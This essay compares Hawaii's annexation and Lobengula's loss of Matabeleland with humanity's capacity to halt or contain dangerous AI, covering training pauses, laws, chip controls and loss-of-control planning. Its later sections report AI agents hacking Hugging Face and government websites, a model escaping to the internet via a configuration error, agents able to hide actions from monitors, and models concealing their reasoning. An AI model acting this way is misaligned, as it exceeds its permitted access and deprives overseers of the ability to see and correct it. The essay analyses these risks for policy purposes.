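Malo had warned that Hawaiians were few, and their number kept falling. Missionaries counted about 108,000 people in the islands in 1836, nearly all of them Hawaiian. By the 1890 census there were about 40,600 Hawaiians, including people of mixed descent, and they made up less than half the population. Measles, smallpox and other imported diseases had killed many Hawaiians, and planters had brought in labourers from China, Japan and Portugal. No government of the time could have prevented most of the deaths.

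The kingdom had more choice about land and trade. In 1848 the king began to divide the land into private holdings, partly in the hope that a foreign conqueror would respect private titles. A law of 1850 let foreigners buy land, although Hawaiian commoners had petitioned against this five years earlier. In 1875 the kingdom signed a treaty that let its sugar into the United States duty-free in return for a promise not to lease a port to any other country. Some Hawaiian politicians, including Joseph Nāwahī, opposed the treaty as a step towards annexation.

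They were right, but the treaty also made the kingdom much richer. Sugar exports rose about tenfold by 1890, and almost all of the sugar went to the United States. The government needed the revenue and had few other ways to get it. But Congress could now wreck the Hawaiian economy by changing a tariff. In 1890 it removed the duty on sugar from every country and gave American growers a subsidy of two cents a pound, which wiped out Hawaii's advantage.

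Most of the sugar money had gone to planters and merchants of American and European descent, and some of them used their new strength against the monarchy. In 1887 an armed militia forced King Kalākaua to sign a constitution that moved most of his power to his ministers. The constitution set property requirements that kept most Hawaiians from voting for the upper house, gave the vote to American and European residents who weren't citizens, and excluded Asians. The same year the kingdom renewed the sugar treaty, this time giving the United States the exclusive right to a naval station at Pearl Harbor, which was most of what the US Navy wanted from Hawaii.

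Dependence gradually reduced Hawaii's capacity to respond, even though many people could see what was happening. Each step toward dependence brought an immediate benefit, such as revenue or a secure market, while the danger was years off and might not arrive. By the time a government wanted to reverse course, it had to fight the people who had grown rich from the earlier steps.

### The overthrow of 1893

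In January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani, Kalākaua's sister and successor, prepared a new constitution to restore the crown's powers. A group of businessmen and lawyers decided to remove her. The American minister in Honolulu, John Stevens, sympathised with them, and on 16 January an American warship landed 162 sailors and marines. The next day the group declared a provisional government, which Stevens quickly recognised. The queen yielded under protest to "the superior force of the United States of America" and asked the American government to reinstate her.

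She was repeating the appeal that had worked in 1843. Grover Cleveland, who became president in March, withdrew a treaty of annexation from the Senate and sent an investigator, whose report blamed Stevens. In December Cleveland told Congress that the United States had committed an act of war without authority. He asked the provisional government to step down, but it refused. He would not use troops to remove it, and Congress did not restore the queen. She had persuaded the president that she was right, but he lacked the authority over the men in Honolulu that the British government had over Paulet.

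In 1897 a new president, William McKinley, tried again to annex Hawaii by treaty. Hawaiian organisations collected about 21,000 signatures against it, equal to more than half of the Hawaiian population, and their delegates took the petition to Washington. The treaty failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. Then the United States went to war with Spain, and Hawaii became useful as a stop on the way to the Philippines. In July 1898 Congress annexed the islands by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority.

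Hawaii's diplomacy of the 1840s was an effective response for as long as the great powers' rivalry lasted. It didn't remove the danger, but it would be odd to call it a failure just because its protection ended. Malo had predicted that large countries would swallow Hawaii, and none did for almost exactly fifty years, from the recognition of 1843 to the overthrow. Because of that diplomacy, two generations of Hawaiians lived under their own laws. During the same period, France made Tahiti a colony, Britain annexed Fiji, and Māori lost most of the North Island.

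The overthrow itself is closer to a capacity failure. A fully united Hawaii could probably have defeated the businessmen's militia in January 1893, but not the US Navy. Arguably it didn't need to defeat the Navy, because Cleveland took office only seven weeks later and would have found it much easier to leave the queen on her throne than to restore her. But her guards would have had to hold Honolulu until then without killing any American sailors, since a battle might have turned Congress against her. She judged the risk too great, and she may have been right.

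A better argument against this verdict is that Hawaii could have acted earlier. If it had refused the sugar treaty and kept land out of foreign hands, planters and merchants might never have become strong enough to overthrow the queen. That policy was available in 1850 and perhaps still in 1875. But it would have left a poorer government to deal with the same epidemics, and Pearl Harbor would still have been valuable to the United States. In 1898 the United States also took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, none of which had a comparable group of American planters to invite it in. Hawaii could probably have stayed independent for longer, but it is much less clear that it could have done so permanently.

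### Lobengula signs

The Ndebele (British writers called them the Matabele) broke away from the Zulu kingdom in the 1820s and moved north, where they dominated the more numerous Shona. Lobengula became their king in 1870. After prospectors found gold to the south in 1886, white men crowded into his capital, Bulawayo, asking for the right to dig. The Boers of the Transvaal, the Portuguese and the Germans were also interested in his country.

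He was wary of all of them, but in February 1888 he signed a treaty with Britain. In the text given in *Lobengula treaty 1888*, he agreed not to correspond with any foreign state, or sell or cede any of his land, without Britain's prior knowledge and approval. This meant giving up the chance to find another ally. Britain did not promise to be his ally or take on any matching duty, which its ministers considered an advantage.

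In September three agents arrived from Cecil Rhodes, a diamond magnate who wanted to bring a strip of Africa from the Cape to Cairo under British rule. To do this he needed a charter from the British government that would let a company govern territory. To get the charter he needed a document signed by the local king, Lobengula, so for the moment Lobengula had something the stronger side needed.

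On 30 October 1888 Lobengula put his mark to the Rudd Concession, named after the leader of the three agents. It gave them exclusive charge of all the metals and minerals in his kingdom, with full power to do whatever they thought necessary to extract them. In return they promised him 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges, £100 a month, and a steamboat or £500. Rhodes's group later sold the concession to the chartered company for a million £1 shares, with a face value equal to more than 800 years of Lobengula's monthly payments.

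Lobengula signed partly because he considered the Boers more dangerous in battle than the British and hoped Britain would keep them out. Dealing with a single large company would also rid him of the many prospectors. Above all he wanted the guns, since he had only 600 to 800 firearms and almost no ammunition. Other African rulers dealt with this problem differently. In West Africa, Samori Touré had his smiths copy European rifles, while Lobengula's neighbour Khama accepted British protection.

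Lobengula could not read the document and relied on a missionary, Charles Helm, to interpret it. Helm said afterwards that the agents had also promised aloud to bring no more than ten white men, not to dig near towns, and to obey the king's laws. None of these promises were in the text. Lobengula understood that white men wanted his country, but not how much of it he was signing away, so a partial failure of perception came before the failure of capacity.

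### The embassy to Queen Victoria

Within weeks of signing the concession, Lobengula began to hear that he had sold his country. He tried almost every peaceful remedy. Early in 1889 he announced that the concession was suspended, and his councillors questioned Helm and one of Rhodes's agents for days. When the first 500 rifles arrived in April, he refused them because taking them would have looked like accepting the deal.

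He had already sent two councillors, Babayane and Mshete, to see Queen Victoria. According to Zimbabwe Field Guide, bypassing local officials by sending envoys to a monarch was a long-established strategy. The officials didn't like it. The British high commissioner at the Cape, who favoured Rhodes, told London that the two men weren't really councillors. He let them sail only after Rhodes had come to terms with his main business rivals, who were backing the trip.

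The queen received them kindly at Windsor in March. They wanted protection against foreign invasion and advice about the white men who came to dig for gold, according to *Lo Bengula* in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Their hosts also showed them the spear of the Zulu king Cetshwayo, whom the British had defeated ten years earlier, and took them to watch army manoeuvres.

The advice they got was sound but came too late. On 15 March 1889 a minister told the House of Commons that the government would advise Lobengula to grant no concessions without careful thought and to give no individuals a monopoly (Hansard, *HC Deb 15 March 1889 vol 333 cc1795-6*). Lobengula had already granted a monopoly, the Rudd Concession. Seven months later the same government gave Rhodes's company its royal charter. *Letters by Njube son of Lobengula* (Stanley, 2017) explains that the concession had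 enabled Rhodes and his partners to get the charter.

The government knew by then that Lobengula rejected the concession. On 23 April he had sent the queen a letter saying that the document contained neither his words nor the words of the men who obtained it. It reached London in June, just as officials were about to approve the charter. One of Rhodes's agents objected that no missionary had witnessed the letter. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, was worried about Portuguese and German expansion and approved the charter anyway.

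Lobengula had to dictate his letters to white traders, so the words may not be his. Hole, a company official turned historian, argued that one of the letters probably did not express the king's own ideas. But the best evidence that Lobengula meant to reject the concession comes from his opponents. *Jameson and Lobengula 1889-90* (Cary, 1977) uses the letters of Leander Starr Jameson, the doctor whom Rhodes sent to Bulawayo to win the king over. On 18 October Jameson made Lobengula compare the original concession with his copy. The king agreed that they matched but denied having understood that he was giving away all the gold. He said he had meant to grant one hole to dig in. Jameson had no reason to invent this answer, because he had hoped not to hear it.

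The letters were also easy to obstruct. John Moffat, Britain's representative in Bulawayo, was friendly to Rhodes and believed that the Ndebele needed to lose their military system. According to Cary, Moffat summoned three traders who had witnessed the April letter, reprimanded them, and insisted that any message to the queen should go through him.

By September Rhodes no longer thought Lobengula's objections mattered. He wrote to an associate that the queen had recognised the concession and that people in Britain "quite understand that savage potentates frequently repudiate". Lobengula's signature had been valuable to Rhodes because British officials treated Lobengula as a king who could dispose of his country's minerals, but they stopped treating his word as decisive when he tried to withdraw it. His legal case was strong, but only the British government could enforce it, and that government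 wanted the charter to go ahead.

Around this time Lobengula is supposed to have asked Helm whether he had ever seen a chameleon catch a fly. It creeps up behind, he said, moving one leg and then another, until it is close enough to dart out its tongue. "England is the chameleon and I am that fly." Helm, who had been the interpreter for the concession, was the only known witness. The saying appears in Basil Williams's biography of Rhodes, which The Spectator's *Cecil Rhodes* reviewed in 1921, six years after Helm's death. Lobengula may well have said it, but if so he was already caught, whereas Malo had written in time for Hawaii to respond.

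### The war of 1893

In 1890 a few hundred settlers and 500 company police marched round the edge of the Ndebele heartland and occupied the Shona country to the east. Many of Lobengula's councillors were furious, but he let the column pass. In 1891 he tried to set a competitor against Rhodes by granting land rights to Eduard Lippert, a German businessman who he thought was Rhodes's enemy. But Lippert had secretly agreed to sell the rights to Rhodes, so the grant gave Rhodes's company the legal claim to the land that it had lacked. The Ndebele didn't find out about the deal until May 1892.

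In July 1893 Ndebele soldiers raided Shona villages near a company settlement, as they had raided the Shona for decades. Jameson, who now ran the territory, decided to go to war. He secretly promised each volunteer 6,000 acres of farmland, 20 gold claims and a share of Lobengula's cattle. Lobengula stopped accepting his monthly payment and again sent envoys to the queen. Officials held them at Cape Town for a few days and then sent them home.

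According to Helion's *First Matabele War (Ndebele War) (1893-1894)*, Lobengula had tried to avoid this war because he and his advisers knew what European weapons would do to men attacking in massed ranks. He probably had fewer than 20,000 soldiers, some of whom carried modern rifles but had little training with them. Helion's account also repeats a claim that he could muster 80,000 spearmen and 20,000 riflemen, which is hard to believe because some estimates put the whole Ndebele population at only about 100,000.

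About 700 company men advanced on Bulawayo in two main columns, with African auxiliaries and several Maxim machine guns, which could fire up to 600 rounds a minute. Khama's men marched with another column from the south. The Ndebele attacked the main force at the Shangani River on 25 October and at Bembezi on 1 November. The company lost only a handful of men in the two battles. Estimates of the Ndebele dead run from several hundred to more than 2,000. Lobengula burned Bulawayo and fled north. In December the Ndebele wiped out a patrol of 34 men who had crossed the Shangani in pursuit of him, but by then they had lost the war. Lobengula sent gold with an offer of peace, but two company troopers stole the gold. He died in January 1894, reportedly of smallpox.

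### Whether unity or earlier action would have saved the Ndebele

Lobengula might have done better by refusing to sign in October 1888, as many of the younger councillors wanted, but Rhodes was not the only one seeking mining rights. That July, Lobengula had granted another group a mining concession covering his whole country, which Rhodes bought for £2,000 and a share in his own concession, and more concession-hunters were waiting. Whites Writing Whiteness' *Two Cecil Rhodes letters* argues that things could not have stayed as they were, because too many mining interests were competing for access.

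Rhodes was also preparing to use force. Cary describes a plan, discussed in 1889, to send 500 men towards the border disguised as prospectors. They would wait for a Ndebele cattle raid, treat it as the start of an invasion, and attack. Frank Johnson, who was to lead them, first told this story in a newspaper in 1930, but a draft contract survives from 7 December 1889, and in letters from that autumn Jameson called for troops to get ready. Rhodes dropped the plan in favour of the peaceful march of 1890. Refusing to sign might have delayed an attack by some years, because one without legal cover would have been harder to defend in London, but Lobengula would still have lacked an army that could stop it.

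Lobengula's soldiers might have won if they had attacked the settlers in 1890, while they were strung out on the march. They later destroyed the Shangani patrol, a small force without machine guns. But a victory might only have brought British reinforcements, as it had for the Zulus, who destroyed a British force at Isandlwana in January 1879. By July the British had sent more troops and broken the Zulu kingdom. Lobengula's envoys had seen the Zulu king's spear on the wall at Windsor. Lobengula could also have tried to move his whole people north across the Zambezi, as his father had moved them north to escape stronger enemies. That might have kept him on the throne for a while, but he would have lost the country he was trying to keep.

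The Ndebele were not fully united either. Some had never accepted Lobengula as the rightful heir, which, according to Zimbabwe Field Guide, affected all his dealings with concession-seekers. When the Rudd Concession turned out badly, he ordered the killing of a councillor who had supported it, along with about 300 of the man's family and followers. The Shona had suffered too many Ndebele raids to help him in 1893. A united people would have bargained better and might have rejected the concession. But more spearmen would not have made much difference at Bembezi, and a more popular king would still have had to send his letters through Moffat. By 1893, the main problem was therefore a lack of capacity.

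The unity argument got something close to a test three years later. In March 1896, while many of the company's police were away on a failed raid into the Transvaal, the Ndebele rose against company rule, and many of the Shona joined them in June. The rebels killed about a tenth of the white settlers. Britain sent troops, as it had against the Zulus. Rhodes met the Ndebele leaders in the Matopo Hills and agreed to give some chiefs salaried posts, but the company kept control of the country.

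## Capacity: what could stop or contain a dangerous AI

By 1893 Lobengula could not have stopped Rhodes even if he had believed every warning about him. People have a large advantage over Lobengula in dealing with AI, because they own the machines it runs on. If the heads of a leading AI company and of its government became certain that one of the company's models was dangerous, they could halt its training, keep it off the market, withdraw it after release, or restrict the chips and data centres that its successors would need. If it had already escaped, they could try to contain it. Some of these steps take only minutes, but the company controls most of the quick ones, and few governments can make a company take them.

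### Halting a training run

Engineers can stop a training run in minutes and save the half-trained model to continue later, and the company needs nobody's permission. The pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026 was narrower than the two weeks without training that is usually described. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. Work on customer products also continued (Fortune, 2026).

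OpenAI used the time to isolate its test systems and extend its monitoring, which had not covered every test and training run in which models used software tools. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A dangerous run should therefore stop about an hour after detection. In July, the alarm came days after the break-in. The new system is expensive because it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

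Within six weeks OpenAI had to pause training again. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

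Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Mythos 5 model during a British government test. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. They stopped anyway, which is some evidence that a company will use this power when it is alarmed enough.

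But each company decided for itself how much to stop and when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident" in its safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

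Halting training also does nothing about a model that is already capable enough to be dangerous, because the company still has the saved copy and can keep running it. OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face attack addressed this problem more directly. It stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored this work in stages.

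### Withholding a release

In August OpenAI also delayed a model called Astra, as its own safety policy required, because early tests suggested that the model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The US government had little to do with the decision. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration". An executive order of 2 June lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, but Fortune (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. In early August the administration announced that it had finished the framework for these reviews, but it did not disclose the contents. OpenAI has since released Astra models.

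By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that some of their companies' models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. The sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is hard to tell how badly the controls failed. Still, the companies' public replies did not dispute that the problem exists.

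One proposal was to reserve the strongest models for use inside the companies. This would keep them away from criminals and careless customers, but it wouldn't contain them, because a company that withholds a model usually goes on running it. The company may also give the model access to valuable computers, to its software and to the work of building the next model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face included some that OpenAI had never released.

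Containing a model means controlling what it can reach, watching what it does, and being able to stop it. Withholding a model from release does none of these, and it lets fewer outsiders examine the model. Monitoring is also getting harder. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

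### Withdrawing a model from use

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users excessively, and it reversed the update within days. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, users who had grown attached to the old one were so upset that about a day later the company promised to restore it for paying customers. That dispute was mostly about the model's personality. A hospital or bank that had built its daily work around a model would have a better reason to object, and might need months to switch.

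Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the trained model), so its developer can't withdraw it. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but people who have already downloaded the model can keep running it on their own machines, change it or pass it on. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, a government can't stop its use by contacting a single company.

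### Who could order a company to stop

Three American states have passed laws on developers of the most advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out developers' duties in New York and California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force | What it requires | Can officials order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
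| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Duties similar to the other two, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | No |

These laws would help officials find out about a danger. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, so the law covers even models that are never sold. But a California official who found such a summary alarming could not order the company to switch the model off. The official could seek a fine if the company had violated its own published framework or failed to report. New York's fines are up to $1 million for a first violation.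 An early version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped during negotiations with the governor.

Even these limited powers may not last. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to sue states with "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal money, according to Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*.

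The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power covers sales in Europe, so it would not stop an American company from training the same model in Texas or using it in its own offices.

Congress considered several bills in September 2026 that would have given Washington more power.

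- John Kennedy, a Republican senator, wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the bill on 16 September.
- Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, proposed safety reviews for advanced AI. A Republican objection stopped that bill too, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported.
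- A group of senators was drafting a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models and also overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

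Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, so we can't tell from Paul's objection how many senators opposed the bill. Paul worried that such an open-ended mandate might apply to search engines or to software that helps doctors with prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Paul's concern about the bill's breadth was reasonable. The bill would also have added little to what a company can already do, beyond requiring it to build the switch before it needed one.

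Of the four, the Sanders-Casar bill would do the most to stop a dangerous model before release. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the new agency would monitor advanced systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. But the bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models now on sale arguably fit that definition, so the agency might have to destroy products that millions of people use.

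Congress has passed none of these proposals. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called the bill "forthcoming". Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto a new version. In September he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

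A president who changed his mind could call the chief executives of the AI companies, and most of them would probably listen. He might also try to use emergency powers. But if a company refused, he would be relying on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and a court might take weeks to decide whether they applied.

### Restricting chips and data centres

Governments have firmer authority over hardware, at least when it crosses a border. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Such controls can work because few companies make these chips or the machines needed to produce them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. The controls also depend on politics. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful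 H200 chips to approved customers in China.

The US government has no comparable system for limiting how much computing power an American company uses. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. Noor describes this in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* as an attempt to gain time for federal safety rules. A moratorium would slow the development of later models, but it would leave existing data centres running, so it would be little use against a model that was already dangerous.

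Restricting hardware is therefore too slow for an emergency, and its effect wears off as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Suppose a country has only a tenth of the computing power it needs to train a dangerous model, and better methods cut the amount needed each year to a third of what it was the year before. After two years the country would need a ninth of the original amount, and a few weeks later it would have enough. Chip smuggling would shorten the delay. A two-year delay could still be very valuable, but only if people used it to make AI safer.

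### When a system is already out of control

If an AI system were already running on computers outside its developer's control, halting its training would not stop it. Planning for this situation has barely begun. When Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University reviewed the field in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), most of the directly relevant work he found was about a year old.

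Several of these studies came from RAND, an American research organisation, in 2025. In Gruetzemacher's summary, Somani and colleagues proposed an emergency preparedness framework that stressed readiness within organisations and coordination between them. Boudreaux and colleagues argued that planning was urgent and outlined how to start, focusing mostly on the institutions that a response would need. Both found fairly basic gaps, since responders would need agreed roles and procedures before they could use any technical tool.

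Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. A response plan is possible only for the costly cases. Responders would first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. They would then have to remove it before restoring those services, or the problem could start again. The impossible cases correspond to a capacity failure, and people can only prepare for them, for example by making critical equipment harder for an AI to take over.

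How to contain a system depends on whether it is working against the responders. If the trouble comes from many AI systems reacting to one another too quickly, an automatic circuit breaker may be enough. Stock exchanges already have these. In the United States, trading stops automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% before mid-afternoon. A system that was deliberately resisting would adapt, so officials would need to escalate. They would start with closer monitoring and isolation, then shut down networks and data centres, and in the worst case cut the power supply. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that cutting power on a large scale could itself be catastrophic.

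It isn't clear who could order the larger steps, because data centres, cables and power stations have many owners. A US law from 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but no court has decided whether an escaped AI would count. Other governments would have to agree to close their own networks. Another 2025 RAND study, by Vermeer, examined three options for stopping such an AI worldwide: shutting down the internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude, and using specialised AI tools against it. The first two would do enormous damage even if they worked. The third would require people to trust one AI to fight another when they had most reason to doubt that they could control AI.

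Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam found a similar gap in AI companies' own safety policies (*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2026). The policies had clear triggers for stronger safeguards and named the people who decide, but they mostly covered what one company would do to prevent harm. They had no clear plan for a case that involved several companies, such as a model that copied itself out of its developer's systems but could not improve itself. No single organisation has authority over the developers, the cloud companies, the power grid and the other services that would have to respond. In a crisis, some of the people in charge might be discussing what to do for the first time.

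Mengesha proposes a public register of response plans. AI companies, cloud providers, utilities and government agencies would write down what they would do in a given emergency, and a public authority would look for gaps. It might find that a cloud company planned to wait for a government order while the government planned to wait for the company's advice. Companies could also put up money they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

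The July attack supports part of this case. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters, and many of them may have had no other way to find out. A register would not have detected the attack, but a standing arrangement for urgent notices might have alerted the victims sooner. Plans can also work less well than expected. In 2019, a few months before COVID-19, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for pandemic preparedness.

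Gruetzemacher thinks making society more resilient would be politically easier than slowing AI down. That is plausible for cheap measures such as circuit breakers, but Mengesha explains why more expensive ones might not happen. A company that keeps spare systems ready for an emergency pays for them itself, while everyone benefits. This is the same free-rider problem as in the five-polity example.

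### The advantage people still have

Despite these gaps, people have a much better starting position than the Ndebele had. Once Rhodes had his charter, he no longer needed anything that Lobengula could withhold. AI systems need electricity and working chips for as long as they run, and people own the power stations, build the chips and repair the machines. People can also inspect a model, change it and retrain it, which no threatened population could do to an invading army. If people noticed a dangerous system early enough and agreed to act, they would not have to win a war to stop it.

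The advantage is smaller if using it is too expensive. As in the lake example, the threshold for acting is the cost divided by the loss. Suppose an escaped system would do $1 trillion of damage, and closing a country's main AI data centres for a week would certainly prevent it. If the closure costs $10 billion, officials should order it when they think the danger is more than 1% likely. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers later come to depend on those data centres, the same closure might cost $300 billion, which would raise the threshold to 30%. Officials could still order the closure, but they would need much stronger evidence to justify it.

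*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that dependence on AI could also weaken people's power over institutions. Companies have needed people as workers and customers, and governments have needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some influence, even between elections. If AI does more of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to consider people's wishes, and those that keep relying on people may lose to competitors that don't. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less from their citizens and often give them less say.

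This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each replacement can be sensible on its own, much as each step that made Hawaii dependent on American sugar buyers brought an immediate benefit. People might still legally own the companies that held the data centres, while AI systems ran those companies, advised the officials who regulated them and wrote most of what voters read. People would then depend on the AI systems to help make and carry out any decision to switch them off.

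People could prevent this forecast from coming true. Voters could tax AI profits, keep certain decisions in human hands, or use obedient AI systems to defend their own interests. The process would also be slow enough for people to notice, although noticing did not save Hawaii. Preparation could keep the off switch usable. If hospitals and food suppliers could manage for a week without AI, the closure in the example might cost $50 billion instead of $300 billion, and the threshold for closure would fall from 30% to 5%. Gruetzemacher similarly argues, in discussing emergency planning, that officials are more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know society can survive it.

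This kind of preparation helps less with open-weight models. A government can order a few companies to close their largest data centres, but it can't easily find every privately owned computer that runs a downloaded model. For now, the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones, and the strongest need expensive hardware to run, which makes them somewhat easier to trace. But if developers keep publishing models as they catch up, people all over the world may have copies of a similar model a few months after the leading companies first build a dangerous one.

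## Timing: whether the chance to act ends before agreement forms

A few months can decide whether a response works, because people need time to believe a warning, agree on what to do, and build what they agreed on. If these steps together take longer than the lead time, the response comes too late, even if nobody acted foolishly.

Suppose people can contain a danger until it is 16 times as large as it was on the day of the warning. If it doubles every six months, it reaches that size after four doublings, or 24 months. If people need six months to believe the warning, six to agree on a response and nine to build it, they finish in time, after 21 months. But if the danger doubles every three months, it reaches that size after 12 months, when they have just agreed on a response and haven't started building it.

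An earlier warning helps less than one might hope.

| Size of the danger when the warning came | Lead time if it doubles every 6 months | Lead time if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half as large | 30 months | 15 months |
| An eighth as large | 42 months | 21 months |

Giving the warning when the danger was half as large would add only one doubling time, which is three months in the fast case. The 21-month response would succeed there only if someone gave the warning when the danger was an eighth as large, and fewer people would have believed it then. It would help more if engineers built the response before anyone knew whether it was necessary, because the 12 months would then be just enough for people to believe the warning and agree to act.

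These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure the danger from AI in units that double, and the steps overlap, since engineers can start designing while politicians are still arguing. But a steady doubling time may also be too optimistic. If the first doubling takes six months and each one after that takes three quarters as long as the last, the chance to act ends after about 16 months. Someone who timed only the first doubling would expect to finish three months early but would finish more than four months late.

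### Why people wait

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people so often act late. A new technology is easy to change while few people use it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. By the time governments tried to remove it, oil companies and carmakers had built their products around it.

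Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to make decisions they could easily reverse if proved wrong. For AI, that might mean keeping hospitals able to work without it, so that people could switch it off without seriously disrupting care.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts wrote for a group of governments, calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared, or it may be too late for any measure to work. Collingridge was mostly concerned with technologies that people could still control late, though at great expense. The dilemma is worse for AI takeover, because people could not act at all after a takeover.

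The report mentions two ways to ease the dilemma. A company or government can decide in advance what evidence would trigger a safeguard, or it can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Deciding in advance lets people settle some of their disagreements when less is at stake. In the lake example, Upham and Netherby could agree in January to start digging if the water rose above a marked stone. They would still have to choose a mark low enough to leave four months for the digging.

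### Bargaining with somebody who is getting stronger

Delay can also make agreement harder to reach. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off settling. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot make a believable promise about its later behavior. Robert Powell developed this argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and showed that large, rapid shifts in power are especially dangerous.

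Suppose two kingdoms both want a valley that will produce 10 a year for the next ten years. The older kingdom has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but a 30% chance from next year on. A war costs each side 10, and the winner gets everything the valley produces. If they fight now, the older kingdom can expect 60 (70% of 100, minus 10) and its rival 20. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful split that gives the older kingdom 70 and its rival 30.

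But next year only nine harvests will remain, and the older kingdom could expect just 17 from a war (30% of 90, minus 10). Its rival would have no reason to leave it more. Even if the older kingdom got this year's whole harvest, peace would be worth only 27 to it, so it fights. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 68%, peace could be worth 61, and the two could settle.

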